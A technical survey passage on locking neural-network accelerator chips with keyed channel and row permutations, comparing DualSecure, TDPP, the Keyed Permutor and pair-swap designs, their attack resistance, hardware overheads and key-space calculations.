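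Huang and colleagues tested the shuffle on an eight-layer image classifier that scored about 92% on CIFAR-10. They shuffled the channels of one convolutional layer at a time, from the second to the sixth. Shuffling any one of these layers was enough to keep accuracy below 20% when the model ran with random keys. They left out the first layer because the order of three colour channels is too easy to guess.

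They did not report how the wrong answers related to the right ones, so $A^{*}$ for their model is unknown, and a few known examples might correct a surrogate's mistakes, as they do for permuted outputs. Experiments suggest that this risk grows as the shuffle is placed closer to the end of the network.

### Early and late layers

In the feature-map study, AprilPyone and Kiya moved their block shuffle from the picture to the network's inner channels, which they call feature maps. They trained five versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, each with the shuffle in a different place. The shuffle mixed all the channels within blocks of two by two pixels, so it was somewhat broader than a pure channel permutation. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

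| Position of the shuffle | Right key | Wrong key | No shuffle | After key search | After fine-tuning on 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 94.83 | 10.74 | 9.94 | 20.17 | 69.42 |
| First group of layers | 95.38 | 9.64 | 10.08 | 16.35 | 78.54 |
| Second group | 95.16 | 10.64 | 6.55 | 23.58 | 74.94 |
| Third group | 95.39 | 10.16 | 10.22 | 50.13 | 80.99 |
| Fourth group | 95.21 | 11.36 | 1.30 | 89.30 | 94.63 |

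With the right key, every version came close to the unprotected model's accuracy of 95.45%. A wrong key reduced all of them to about 10%, the level of guessing. Judged by these accuracies alone, the five positions look equally good.

The positions differ in how well they resist two attacks. Both attacks assume that the attacker has the stored weights and some labelled images, and knows where the shuffle is. The first, a key search, starts with a random order, swaps two entries at a time and undoes any swap that lowers accuracy. It failed against the early positions but recovered 89.30% accuracy at the last one, even though that position had the most possible keys. The second attack, fine-tuning, almost completely removed the lock at the last position with 1,000 images, and reached 87.43% accuracy with only 100.

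Without any shuffle, the fourth group's score is 1.30%, whereas answers unrelated to the pictures would be right about 10% of the time. The errors therefore follow a pattern that an attacker can use. After this position, the network only averages each channel and applies one fully connected layer. The features that distinguish cats from ships are already complete, so a shuffle here is not much better than renaming the outputs.

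These figures support permuting an early inner layer, but an attacker with the weights and 1,000 labelled images still reached 69 to 79% at the first three positions. The table has no results for an attacker who can't read the weights and has only the model's answers.

### Segmentation, where pixels must stay in place

Semantic segmentation models label every pixel of a picture, for instance as road, person or sky. Pixel shuffling suits this task badly because the output has to line up with the picture.

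Ito, AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *Access Control Using Spatially Invariant Permutation of Feature Maps*, replaced the block shuffle with a pure channel permutation. They chose one feature map, reordered its channels in the same way at every pixel so that each value kept its position in the picture, and trained the network with that order in place. They used PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object plus background, and tested on 1,449 images. The usual score is mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the area they cover together, and averaged over the classes.

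The unprotected network scored 59.7%. A network protected by a permutation just before the final layer scored 58.9% with the right key, 16.0% with no permutation applied and zero with wrong keys. Pixel shuffling did much worse on the same task. Two-pixel blocks gave 54.5% with the right key and 48.0% with a wrong one, so the key gave little protection. 32-pixel blocks gave only 10.6% even with the right key.

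The defence failed at one position, the end of the network's main body. Wrong keys scored zero there, but leaving the permutation out gave 53.3%, close to the 57.6% with the right key. An attacker who bypassed the permutation would have had a model that worked nearly as well, and tests with random keys alone would not have revealed this.

This weakness did not recur in the larger study by Ito, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), *Access Control of Semantic Segmentation Models Using Encrypted Feature Maps*, where a model permuted at the same position scored 3.8% without the permutation. The dataset and general architecture were the same but the training differed, so the strength of a trained-in lock can evidently vary between training runs. Before shipping a model, owners should test how well it performs without the permutation.

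The 2022 study also gives the best evidence that wrong answers from an inner shuffle can be useless. In the example pictures, the locked model labelled everything as background, so renaming the classes could not recover any objects. The scores of about 3.5% at the last position fit this, because a map of only background scores roughly 73% on the background class and zero on the other 20, which averages to about 3.5% across all 21 classes.

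Ito and colleagues found that permuting channels at some positions reduced accuracy even with the right key. At three places inside the network's main body, the right-key score fell to between 34 and 51%, from 58.9% without protection. They attribute this to *residual connections*, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. These connections have no weights that can adapt to a new channel order, as a convolutional layer does. An owner who permutes a finished network must either reorder everything the residual connections reach or shuffle only the branch that enters the convolution.

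Ito and colleagues recommend permuting just before the final layer for accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 attacks are evidence against that position. The final layer of one of Ito and colleagues' networks combines 512 channels into 21 class scores at each pixel, so an attacker who retrained only that layer would have 10,752 weights to relearn. Their own attack retrained the model on a tenth of the training data and recovered about 70% of the protected score, 41.7% against 59.2% on one network and 46.2% against 65.4% on the other. Some of that recovery may come from the network's main body, which started from publicly available weights.

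A chip designer can avoid this conflict by reordering the weights after training, as Huang and colleagues do. If the reordering covers every path, accuracy with the key is the same wherever the permutation is placed, so the designer can choose the layer that best resists attack.

*Access Control with Encrypted Feature Maps for Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that channel permutation also worked for object detection on the networks of the time, while encrypting the input images did not. The 2026 results of Sueyoshi and colleagues show that this limitation of encrypted input images doesn't apply to vision transformers with matching weights.

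### One permutation, or a new one for each session

The locks above keep the same order until the owner changes the weights. How much safer a new order for each session would be depends on whether the lock permutes inputs, inner channels or outputs.

Changing the key every session adds very little protection when the outputs are permuted. The attacker can send the same few known images at the start of each session to learn which output stands for which class, then combine the answers recorded across all sessions.

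If inputs are permuted with a different key in each session, a recording of many sessions contains inputs in different orders. Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation without Key Management*, tested a more extreme version, with independent keys for every image. They shuffled pixels within small squares, reordered the colour channels, and fine-tuned a vision transformer on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Mean intersection over union was 61.6% for the unprotected model, 56.1% with four-pixel squares and 44.5% with 16-pixel squares. The model had no single order to learn, so it must have relied on properties that every shuffle preserves, such as the average brightness of a square.

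Changing keys therefore doesn't make a recording useless if the blocks are small, though it does remove the clues that a fixed key leaves behind. Ranke and colleagues found that networks could exploit regularities from a fixed key as shortcuts on some tasks. Permuting the whole picture would leave much less to learn across sessions, but the order is constant within each session, so a long one would still give the eavesdropper a consistent training set.

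If the inner channels were put in a new order for each session, the same picture could get different wrong answers each time, which would make the mistakes harder to learn and correct.

Changing the key also requires changing the stored weights. Huang and colleagues' chip downloads the same key at every start because the weights in its cells stay in the same order. A new order would mean rewriting a whole layer of those cells. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that if the owner trained the network with the permutation in place, replacing a compromised key means repeating the whole training. Changing the order every session is more practical on a processor that loads its weights from ordinary memory, because it can reorder them as it loads them.

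## Building the permutation into a chip

To lock an inner layer, a chip needs a circuit between that layer's crossbar and the layer before it. The circuit receives the channels in their ordinary order and must deliver them in the stored order, but only while it holds the key. DualSecure, the scheme by Huang and colleagues, uses a small memory array for this. Most later designs use switches, which need less space, and some save more space by limiting how far a signal can move.

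### DualSecure's shuffle array

The owner picks a random order for one layer's input channels and writes the weights into the crossbar with their rows in that order. The order is the key, and it stays on a server. When an authorised user starts the chip, the channels reach the right weights as follows:

1. The chip downloads the key and writes it into an SRAM array in front of the crossbar.
2. The previous layer's outputs enter the rows of the SRAM array in their ordinary order.
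3. They leave by its columns in the shuffled order.
4. Each column drives the crossbar row that holds the weights for its channel.

The SRAM array is itself a compute-in-memory array, but it multiplies by zeros and ones. Each column holds a one-hot code, which is a single 1 with zeros everywhere else, and the position of the 1 selects the input that the column passes on. With three channels, the array might hold this pattern:

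$$\begin{pmatrix}x_1&x_2&x_3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}x_3&x_1&x_2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column of the matrix has its 1 in the third row, so channel 3 goes to the first row of the crossbar, where the owner stored that channel's weights. A different matrix would send another channel there.

Non-volatile cells would be smaller than SRAM, but they would keep the key when the power goes off, and the chip would have to rewrite them at every start, which is slow. The simulated chip splits each eight-bit signal into single bits, so each column of the shuffle array outputs only a 0 or a 1. A simple one-bit sensing circuit can read this output, whereas the crossbar needs a converter that distinguishes many levels.

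Huang and colleagues give these figures for arrays of 128 rows and 128 columns, simulated for a 40-nanometre manufacturing process:

| | Weight array | Shuffle array |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the memory cells | 855 µm² | 5,994 µm² |
| Area including the surrounding circuits | 7,030 µm² | 8,646 µm² |
| Delay | 145.8 ns | 1.4 ns |
| Energy per operation | 150.5 pJ | 34.9 pJ |

They give the areas in mm², which is impossible for blocks this small, so they must mean µm². The areas they list for the parts of the weight array add up to 7,677 µm², slightly more than the total they report.

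Giving every weight array its own shuffle array would more than double the chip's area. However, a shuffle array is about a hundred times faster than a weight array, so several weight arrays can share one. Convolutional layers suit this sharing well. In one common layout, each position in the filter's window has its own array, so a three-by-three filter occupies nine arrays, all of which need the channels in the same order.

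### Why the first and last layers stay unlocked

Huang and colleagues did not shuffle the fully connected layers at the end of the network or the first layer, whose three colour channels are too easy to guess.

The design skips the fully connected layers because shuffling them would take too much hardware. A convolutional layer reuses its weights across the picture, so a small shuffle array serves many calculations. A fully connected layer uses each weight once per picture and has a separate row of weights for every value it receives. A one-hot array that can put $N$ inputs in any order needs $N^2$ cells. If 512 channels of four by four values enter a fully connected layer, the layer has 8,192 inputs, and shuffling them fully would take about 67 million cells.

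This reason applies only to one-hot arrays. Circuits that swap neighbouring inputs can lock a fully connected layer with little overhead, but a lock near the end of a network has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

### Results with random keys

Huang and colleagues ran their eight-layer classifier, VGG-8, with one to five shuffled layers. Shuffling one layer was enough to keep its accuracy below 20%.

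The attacker in this test only loads random keys. Huang and colleagues did not test an attacker who improves a key step by step or retrains the network. The test therefore shows that one layer is enough to spoil the model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much work it takes to repair them.

Since locking one layer was enough, Huang and colleagues calculated the overhead of locking each layer alone. The area overhead stayed below 10% of the chip and the energy overhead below 5%, for weights of two, four or eight bits. Shuffling every layer takes far more area, roughly 50% extra with two-bit weights.

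Permuting an early layer takes less chip area because it has fewer channels. The energy used hardly depends on the layer, because deeper layers have more channels but smaller feature maps. If the number of channels doubles while the maps halve in width and height, a full shuffle needs four times as many cells but runs at a quarter of the positions.

The shuffle array's relative overhead is larger when weights have low precision. Each simulated cell holds one bit, so an eight-bit weight occupies eight cells, each in a different array, and a two-bit weight occupies two. With lower precision, the part of the chip that the shuffle array protects shrinks, but the shuffle array stays the same size.

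The permutation identity guarantees the key holder full accuracy only if the sums are exact. When a layer has more channels than one array has rows, several arrays each compute part of the sum, and converters round each part before digital logic adds them. Moving a channel to another array therefore changes the parts that get rounded. DualSecure also tunes the weights to each chip's converters. An owner should do this after the shuffle, so that the tuning covers the final arrangement.

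### Shuffling only the most significant bits

Each bit of a weight has its own array, so a chip can shuffle some bits and leave the rest in order. Huang and colleagues found that shuffling the two most significant bits of eight-bit weights caused most of the drop in accuracy, while the energy overhead grew in proportion to the number of bits shuffled.

A small example shows why two bits are enough. In binary, 200 is 11001000 and 10 is 00001010. If these two weights exchange their top two bits, they become 8 and 202. Each weight keeps its six lower bits, but the two values have nearly swapped.

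This saving is reasonable if the owner only wants to stop a thief who can't read the cells. It is riskier against a laboratory that can, because the laboratory would find the six lower bits in the true channel order and could use them to restore the order of the top bits. Many chips store negative numbers in a form called two's complement, in which +5 is 00000101 and −5 is 11111011. In this form, the third bit equals the top two for every weight from −32 to 31. Most trained weights are small, so the laboratory could compare a row of third bits with each shuffled row of top bits, column by column, and look for the best match. Shuffling all eight bits in the same order removes this clue, and in the simulation it increased energy use by no more than about 4%.

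### Hiding which rows belong together

Also in 2020, Zou, Zhu and colleagues proposed a lock for chips that represent each weight as the difference between two cells (*Security Enhancement for RRAM Computing System through Obfuscating Crossbar Row Connections*). These chips store a layer in two crossbars, one for the positive parts of the weights and one for the negative. The lock hides which row of the negative crossbar belongs to which row of the positive one.

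Suppose a column has positive parts (5, 0, 3) and negative parts (0, 4, 0), so its weights are (5, −4, 3). For the inputs (1, 2, 3), the correct sum is $5-8+9=6$. If the owner stores the negative parts in the order (4, 0, 0), somebody who subtracts them from the positive parts row by row gets the weights (1, 0, 3) and a sum of $1+0+9=10$. The chip uses the key to send the second input to the first row of the negative crossbar, which restores the correct sum of 6.

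Models extracted with the wrong pairing scored below 20%, and Zou and colleagues estimate that an exhaustive search would take more than $(16!)^{17}$ trials. The number 16 comes from the hardware design, which assumes a crossbar with 256 rows, driven 16 at a time through multiplexers (switches that connect one of several wires to a shared circuit). A chip that already uses multiplexers to share its converters needs little extra circuitry for the lock.

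Wang and colleagues (2021) hid the column connections instead. According to the review by Zou and colleagues, Wang's design divides the crossbars into small groups of cells and uses multiplexers to set how the groups in one crossbar connect to those in the next. Zou and colleagues also classify DualSecure as a column method, even though the owner reorders rows. Both descriptions fit because DualSecure's shuffle array lies between the columns of one layer and the rows of the next.

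Both multiplexer designs depend on how many rows the chip drives at once. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), whose group designed the row circuit, acknowledge in *TDPP* that it works only with exactly 16 active rows. The column circuit accepts other numbers, but larger groups leave fewer ways to arrange them. With 128 of 256 rows active, each crossbar contains two sets of two groups, which gives $2!\times2!=4$ arrangements. Some recent chips can drive all their rows at once, which leaves the column circuit nothing to rearrange. An engineer who speeds up the chip by activating more rows could therefore weaken the lock without noticing.

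### Permuting both rows and columns

TDPP (two-dimensional permutation-based protection) avoids this dependence by moving the permutation out of the crossbars. Zou and colleagues put the permutation circuit in the digital logic that such a chip already uses to add each layer's partial sums and apply the nonlinear step.

The owner permutes the rows and the columns of every weight matrix. With four channels, the row order might move rows 1, 2, 3 and 4 to positions 3, 4, 1 and 2, while the column order moves columns 1, 2, 3 and 4 to positions 2, 3, 4 and 1. The chip then processes a layer in these steps:

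1. The permutation circuit rearranges the inputs from $(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)$ to $(x_3,x_4,x_1,x_2)$.
2. The crossbars multiply them by the stored weights.
3. Digital logic adds the partial sums, pools them and applies the nonlinear step. Each of these operations treats every channel separately, so the order does no harm.
4. The results arrive as $(y_4,y_1,y_2,y_3)$, and the same circuit restores the order $(y_1,y_2,y_3,y_4)$ for the next layer.

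The circuit is a Beneš network, a standard arrangement of small switches that can produce every possible order. Each switch has two inputs and two outputs and passes its signals either straight through or crossed, depending on one bit of the key. A network for $N=2^b$ signals needs $\frac{N}{2}(2b-1)$ switches, so it grows much more slowly than a one-hot array:

| Channels | Beneš switches | One-hot cells |
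|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56 | 256 |
| 64 | 352 | 4,096 |
| 128 | 832 | 16,384 |
| 256 | 1,920 | 65,536 |

With hundreds of channels, the network is clearly the better choice, even though a switch is larger than a memory cell, particularly if it carries all eight bits of a signal at once. The designer can shrink the network further by splitting it. Sixteen networks of 16 channels have 896 switches in total, 53% fewer than one network of 256 channels, but each channel can then move only within its own group of 16.

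A layer narrower than the crossbar can reveal part of its permutation. If a two-row matrix is placed in permuted positions in a four-row crossbar, the two empty rows show where the used rows went, and the number of possible orders falls from 24 to 4. Zou and colleagues solve this by packing the used rows together and keeping a separate list of their proper positions in volatile memory.

TDPP can also lock a first layer, because it permutes individual rows of the weight matrix and not only whole colour channels. Zou and colleagues tried this on LeNet, a small image classifier that scored 76.22% on CIFAR-10. Its first layer has 75 rows, one for each of the three colours at each of 25 window positions, so the rows can be ordered in $75!$ ways, compared with six for the three colour channels. Permuting 25 rows reduced accuracy to 49.49%, 50 rows to 28.01% and all 75 to 19.60%.

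### Two mistakes to avoid with TDPP

Zou and colleagues propose to undo the column permutation by reversing the list of results, applying the same permutation again and reversing the list once more. This works in their four-channel example, which shifts every column by one place, but not in general. For example, a permutation that swaps only the first two of four channels turns $(a,b,c,d)$ into $(b,a,c,d)$. Reversing gives $(d,c,a,b)$, swapping the first two gives $(c,d,a,b)$, and reversing again gives $(b,a,d,c)$ instead of $(a,b,c,d)$, so the key holder would get wrong answers.

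A designer can undo any permutation with the same Beneš network by reversing the order of the columns' switch settings, so that the first column takes the last column's settings. This works because the network is symmetrical about its middle and a switch that crosses two signals uncrosses them when applied again.

The other mistake concerns the keys. To save storage, Zou and colleagues use the same key for a layer's rows and its columns. In chips that process one layer at a time, they also use that key for every layer. Write $W$ for a layer's original weights and $P$ for the permutation, and assume that the rows follow the channels, one group per window position, as in the paper's data-flow example. The stored weights are then $PWP^{T}$, and for a permuted input $Px$ the crossbar computes

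$$(PWP^{T})^{T}Px=PW^{T}P^{T}Px=P(W^{T}x)$$

The result comes out in order $P$, which is the order the next layer's stored rows need. Someone who copied the stored weights could therefore connect all the inner layers directly, without knowing $P$. Only the first layer's inputs and the last layer's outputs would be out of order. The chip's own circuit would give no better protection, because with any wrong key it would undo a wrong order after one layer and apply the same wrong order before the next, so the two steps would cancel.

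Zou and colleagues permuted all the layers of CIFAR-10 image classifiers and measured the accuracy an attacker got by copying the weights in their stored order.

| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet18 | GoogleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 86.58 | 91.21 | 93.27 | 79.88 |
| One key for all layers, swaps within pairs | 24.77 | 15.94 | 12.82 | 9.99 |
| One key for all layers, groups of four | 10.45 | 10.02 | 9.88 | 10.00 |
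| A key for each layer, swaps within pairs | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

A shared key did slightly worse with pairs, but otherwise both versions look equally strong. These figures can't rule out the weakness, because scrambled output names alone would reduce accuracy to about 10%. A designer needs to know $A^{*}$, the accuracy after the best renaming of the outputs. Giving each layer its own key prevents the cancellation. Zou and colleagues also suggest separate keys, to make the key harder to guess.

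Permuting the columns as well as the rows adds a secret only at the final outputs, where it amounts to renaming the classes. Between two layers, an attacker only needs to know how the columns of the first match the rows of the second. With $N$ channels there are $N!$ possible matches, whether the owner reorders the rows, the columns or both. An owner who gives each layer's rows a separate key can therefore leave the columns in their original order and save a pass through the permutation circuit.

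### What the switches cost

A chip that processes its layers in turn needs just one TDPP circuit. With a 256-channel network and eight-bit memory cells, the circuit added less than 0.16% to the area of the crossbars and less than 0.26% to their power. Chips that process many layers at once need a circuit in each tile (a block of crossbars with its own buffer and logic), which raised the overhead to at most about 2.5%. These figures include storage for the key but not the circuit that generates it. Zou and colleagues also left out defects in the memory cells and the resistance of the wires, so they did not test whether a key holder keeps full accuracy on a physical chip.

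Zou and colleagues' headline claim is that TDPP needs up to 1,218 times less area and 2,815 times less power than earlier methods. Both numbers come from the comparison that favours TDPP most, which sets one TDPP circuit for a chip of 100 tiles with one-bit cells against the column circuit driving two rows at a time. With eight-bit cells, 128 active rows and a TDPP circuit in every tile, TDPP needs only about 2.4 times less area than the column circuit. They did not include DualSecure's shuffle array in the comparison.

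According to RRAM-Info's August trade report *Peking University researchers develop OmniGuard*, the 2026 OmniGuard framework also uses small Beneš networks to permute stored data bit by bit, so an attacker who reads the array gets scrambled values. It adds 3% to the chip's area and 5% to its energy use. A separate part of the framework uses AES, run inside a memory array, to encrypt data travelling between the chip and external memory. RRAM-Info attributes the framework's reported gains in speed and power to this part, so a designer shouldn't expect the shuffle itself to make a chip faster.

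### The Keyed Permutor and its triplets

Rahman and Burleson's Keyed Permutor puts the switches directly between the inputs and the crossbar's rows. They chose what they call triplet swaps to get many keys from little hardware. They report about $2^{109}$ keys and 2.34% more transistors for a 128 × 128 array.

Both figures fit a circuit that divides the rows into groups of three and lets the key choose one of six orders within each group. The 128 rows make 42 groups with two rows left over, which gives $6^{42}$, or about $2^{108.6}$, possible arrangements. Each row would need three switches, one for each input that can reach it. A row has 128 cells with one transistor each, so three switches would equal $3/128$, or 2.34%, of its transistor count.

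If the circuit works this way, each input can reach only three rows, though they may be far apart. A full permutation of 128 rows would have about $2^{716}$ possible orders. More importantly, a random key for the triplets would send a third of the inputs to the correct rows on average, compared with about one in 128 for a random full permutation. Partly correct keys can restore some of a model's accuracy, so a designer can't assume that results for full permutations apply to triplets.

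The TDPP results are somewhat reassuring, since swaps within pairs were enough to ruin four models when every layer had its own key. But those results provide little evidence about a single layer locked with triplets, which Rahman and Burleson did not test. They filled the array with predefined weights instead of trained ones, fed in handwritten digits and recorded radio signals, and measured the circuit's behaviour. They did not measure a model's accuracy, with or without the key, or the success of any attack.

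In a simulation of a 256-row, 128-column array at 45 nanometres, the secured design had 5.5% more delay and used 9.8% more power than the unprotected one. These figures may include two extra columns that carry a watermark, the other half of the proposal. The current leaving the columns, which is the layer's result, fell by 8.8%. A drop of this size could shift the answers unless the owner recalibrates the converters. The array didn't hold a trained model, so it is unknown how much accuracy the key holder would lose.

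### Pair swaps combined with sign changes

Rajendran and colleagues use an even simpler circuit for networks whose weights and signals are all +1 or −1. One key bit per pair of rows controls whether the two rows swap places, and another bit per row controls whether its weights change sign. The chip makes the same changes to the inputs. Changing the sign of both a weight and its input leaves their product unchanged, since $(-w)(-x)=wx$. Swapping a pair twice restores its order, so undoing the permutation requires no mirrored settings. The circuit consists of multiplexers and simple logic gates, and adds less than 1% to the total power.

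They tested three versions on a digit classifier with three fully connected layers, which scored 96.74% with the key. The figures are percentage accuracies for someone who runs the stored weights without the key.

| Locked layers | Row swaps and row sign changes | Column swaps and column sign changes | Column swaps and row sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.42 | 8.97 | 10.8 |
| Second | 9.85 | 7.66 | 9.25 |
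| Third | 13.3 | 9.49 | 13.08 |
| All three | 10.51 | 10.22 | 9.67 |

The first layer has 784 inputs, so the circuit needs 392 key bits for its row swaps, while a one-hot array for the same inputs would have over 600,000 cells. This makes it practical to lock the fully connected layers that DualSecure leaves out. However, every version combines swaps with sign changes, so the effect of the swaps alone can't be determined from the results. Recognising handwritten digits is also an easy task, and Rajendran and colleagues didn't try to undo the lock.

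Changing the sign of a whole column requires a small correction. These networks output +1 when a sum is at or above a threshold and −1 when it is below. If the chip reverses the signs of the sum and the threshold, then reverses the output, a sum equal to the threshold gives −1 when it should give +1. Rajendran and colleagues fix this by adding 2 to the stored threshold of every reversed column. This doesn't change any other output because the sums and thresholds in their network are always even.

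Networks with more precise weights can use a similar method. *Enhancing Security of Memristor Computing System Through Secure Weight Mapping* (2022) proposes storing selected columns with all their bits flipped, so that an attacker can't tell which columns are flipped. Zou and colleagues object in the TDPP paper that flipped columns may produce a wider range of sums, and the chip may then need more precise converters. Permuting rows doesn't change the range of the sums.

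### Comparing the circuits

The published overheads use such different baselines that ranking the circuits by percentage would be misleading.

| Circuit | Where an input can go | Reported overhead | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM shuffle array | Any row of the array | Under 10% area and 5% energy, for one locked layer | Whole chip, 40 nm |
| One Beneš network per chip | Anywhere in its group of up to 256 | Under 0.16% area and 0.26% power | Crossbars, 32 nm |
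| One Beneš network per tile | Anywhere in its group of up to 256 | Up to about 2.5% area or power | Crossbars, 32 nm |
| Triplet swaps | Apparently three rows | 2.34% more transistors, 5.5% delay, 9.8% power | One array, 45 nm |
| Pair swaps with sign changes | Two rows | Under 1% power | Total power |

All these figures come from simulations or estimates. A designer should simulate the two or three most promising circuits with the intended model, using the same manufacturing process for each and comparing each with the same unprotected chip.

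### A checklist for layer, width, bits and circuit

1. Begin with the second or third convolutional layer, where the area cost is low and the attacks on trained-in locks were less successful than at the end of the network. Trace every path that carries the permuted channels, including residual connections, and make sure each one ends at weights in the matching order.
2. Count the channels in that layer, and then count how many rows each channel can actually reach. If the layer is too narrow, choose a wider one, permute individual rows as TDPP does, or add fake rows as Huang and colleagues suggest.
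3. Shuffle the two most significant bits if the only concern is a thief who can't read the cells. If a laboratory might read them, shuffle all the bits in the same order.
4. Use a Beneš network for wide layers, or where the signals already pass through shared digital logic. A shuffle array is simpler to add in front of a single narrow layer. Choose pair or triplet swaps only after measuring the trained model's accuracy with random keys, with no permutation and with partly correct keys.
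5. Give neighbouring layers different keys, and check that the permutations do not cancel between them.
6. Tune the weights after putting the permutation in place, and then measure accuracy with the correct key on the physical chip.

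## Choosing the key's size and keeping it secret

The number of possible keys depends on how many channels the owner shuffles and how far the circuit can move each one. Engineers usually give such numbers in bits, where $b$ bits means $2^b$ possibilities. For comparison, the shortest AES key has 128 bits.

### Counting the keys

| What the key reorders | Possible orders | In bits | Average number a random guess places correctly |
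|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colour channels | 3! = 6 | 2.6 | 1 of 3 |
| 10 output classes | 10! = 3,628,800 | 22 | 1 of 10 |
| 32 channels, any order | 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ | 118 | 1 of 32 |
| 128 channels, any order | 128! ≈ 3.9 × 10²¹⁵ | 716 | 1 of 128 |
| 128 rows, swaps within groups of three | 6⁴² ≈ 4.8 × 10³² | 109 | 44 of 128 |
| 128 rows, swaps within pairs | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 64 | 64 of 128 |

Trying every order of ten output classes would take about an hour at a thousand guesses a second. Trying every order of 32 channels would take about $8\times10^{15}$ years, even at a trillion guesses a second. A key that can select any order of the channels exceeds 128 bits once there are 35 channels.

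The row for groups of three describes Rahman and Burleson's Keyed Permutor, assuming it has 42 independent groups. Its key space is close in size to that of 32 freely shuffled channels, but the two locks differ greatly in the last column.

A key can have more possible values than there are ways to order the channels. The Beneš network that Zou and colleagues use for 256 channels takes a 1,920-bit key, one bit per switch, but 256 channels have only about $2^{1684}$ orders. Many switch settings therefore produce the same order, so a designer should count the possible orders rather than rely on the key's length.

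### Keys that are nearly right

An attacker doesn't need the exact key. Huang and colleagues tested keys that placed only some of 128 channels correctly, and found that the model's accuracy rose with the number of correct channels. With 64 correct, the model was already too accurate for the defence to be secure.

How likely is a random key to do that? They bound the probability that at least $n$ of $N$ channels match:

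1. Choose which $n$ channels are correct. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ ways to do this.
2. Put the other $N-n$ channels in any order, which gives $(N-n)!$ ways.
3. Divide by the $N!$ possible keys.

The width then cancels out:

$$\Pr(\text{at least } n \text{ correct})\ \le\ \frac{\binom{N}{n}(N-n)!}{N!}=\frac{N!}{n!\,(N-n)!}\cdot\frac{(N-n)!}{N!}=\frac{1}{n!}$$

This is an upper bound because some of the channels in step 2 may also be in the correct position, and the formula then counts the same key more than once. With three channels, one of the six orders has all three in the correct position, three have exactly one, and two have none. The chance that at least one channel is in the correct position is therefore 4/6, while the bound is 1.

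For $n=64$ the bound is about $10^{-89}$, so nobody will get half of 128 channels right by luck. Huang and colleagues also drew ten million random keys, and the matches they counted agreed with the bound for small $n$. The best key in a sample of that size should have only about ten matches.

Since $N$ cancels, a random key is about as likely to place eight channels correctly in a layer of 256 as in a layer of 32. A wider layer is safer only because the attacker needs more correct channels to get a useful model. The designer therefore has to measure how many correct channels make the model useful. If 25 are needed, the chance per guess is below $10^{-25}$. If eight are enough, the bound is one in 40,320, which is far too high when an attacker can test guesses on a computer.

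The bound assumes that every channel can move to any position, which swaps within groups of three don't allow. Under the 42-group reading of the Keyed Permutor, roughly one random key in 450 would place at least half of the 128 rows correctly, compared with fewer than one in $10^{89}$ for a full shuffle. Half may not be the right threshold for that circuit, but $2^{109}$ is clearly a poor measure of its strength.

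Swaps within pairs are weaker still. In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier lock by Rajendran's group that only swapped neighbouring columns. It nominally had $2^{768}$ keys, but the digit classifier reportedly still scored about 53% without a key. Zou and colleagues looked for the smallest correct part of a key that raised accuracy by at least five points. With pair swaps and one key for all layers, 13 correct bits, about a tenth of the key, were enough in three of their four models.

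Separate keys for several layers help if the attacker has to get them all right together. Their bits then add up, so two layers of 128 channels give about 1,432 bits. When Zou and colleagues locked all five layers of LeNet separately, correctly guessing whole layers did not improve accuracy until all five were right.

The percentage of a key that is correct depends on whether it is measured in bits or in channels. In a 256-channel Beneš network, each signal passes through 15 switches. If 95% of the key bits are correct, a signal has a $0.95^{15}$ chance of meeting only correctly set switches, so about 46% of the channels arrive in the right place.

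These probabilities apply only to blind guessing, where the attacker tries random keys and learns nothing from the wrong ones. An attacker who improves a key step by step needs far fewer tries.

### Adding fake rows

If a layer has too few channels for a strong key, Huang and colleagues suggest inserting fake rows of weights into the crossbar. The column of the shuffle array that feeds a fake row contains only zeros, so the row receives no signal and adds nothing to the sums. The key then also determines which rows are fake.

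Let $M=N+k$ be the total number of rows, where $N$ are real and $k$ are fake. The owner can choose the positions of the fake rows in $\binom{M}{k}$ ways and order the real rows in $N!$ ways, which gives $M!/k!$ keys. We divide by $k!$ because swapping two fake rows changes nothing. With 32 real channels, adding 16 fake rows increases the key space from about 118 bits to 159. Adding 16 real channels instead would increase it to 203.

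The bound on partial matches becomes

$$\frac{\binom{N}{n}\,(M-n)!/k!}{M!/k!}=\frac{1}{n!}\times\frac{N(N-1)\cdots(N-n+1)}{M(M-1)\cdots(M-n+1)}$$

For eight matches, it falls by a factor of 36, from about $2.5\times10^{-5}$ to $7\times10^{-7}$. This requires 48 crossbar rows instead of 32, and 1,536 cells in the shuffle array instead of 1,024.

That is a modest gain if eight correct channels would already give the attacker a useful model. In that case, a wider layer is the better choice, if the model has one. Huang and colleagues argue that fake rows are practical because developers usually fix a model's layer widths without knowing the hardware, and fake rows let the chip designer adjust the size of the lock afterwards.

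Someone who can read the cells may be able to tell the fake rows from the real ones. If the fake cells are blank, they can discard those rows and are left with the original 32 channels. Filling the fake cells with plausible weights prevents this, but Zou and colleagues warn that stray currents can then add noise to the results. Their own design leaves unused cells in a high-resistance state and switches off the rows containing them.

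### Making a long permutation from a short secret

Locks with many separate keys can need a lot of key storage. Zou and colleagues give the example of a weight matrix with about 4,096 rows and columns, split into 256 blocks. A separate 1,920-bit key for the rows of each block would take 491,520 bits, or about 60 kilobytes, before counting the columns. They avoid this by reusing keys, which causes the weaknesses described in the previous section.

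The designer can also store one short secret and compute the full key from it. A key derivation function is a cryptographic function that turns a secret and a label, such as a layer number, into as many key bits as the designer needs. Rajendran and colleagues recommend one when the output of a physical unclonable function (PUF) is too short. Their row lock for three layers uses 2,712 key bits if every swap and sign change has its own bits, or 1,808 if the swaps reuse bits from the sign changes.

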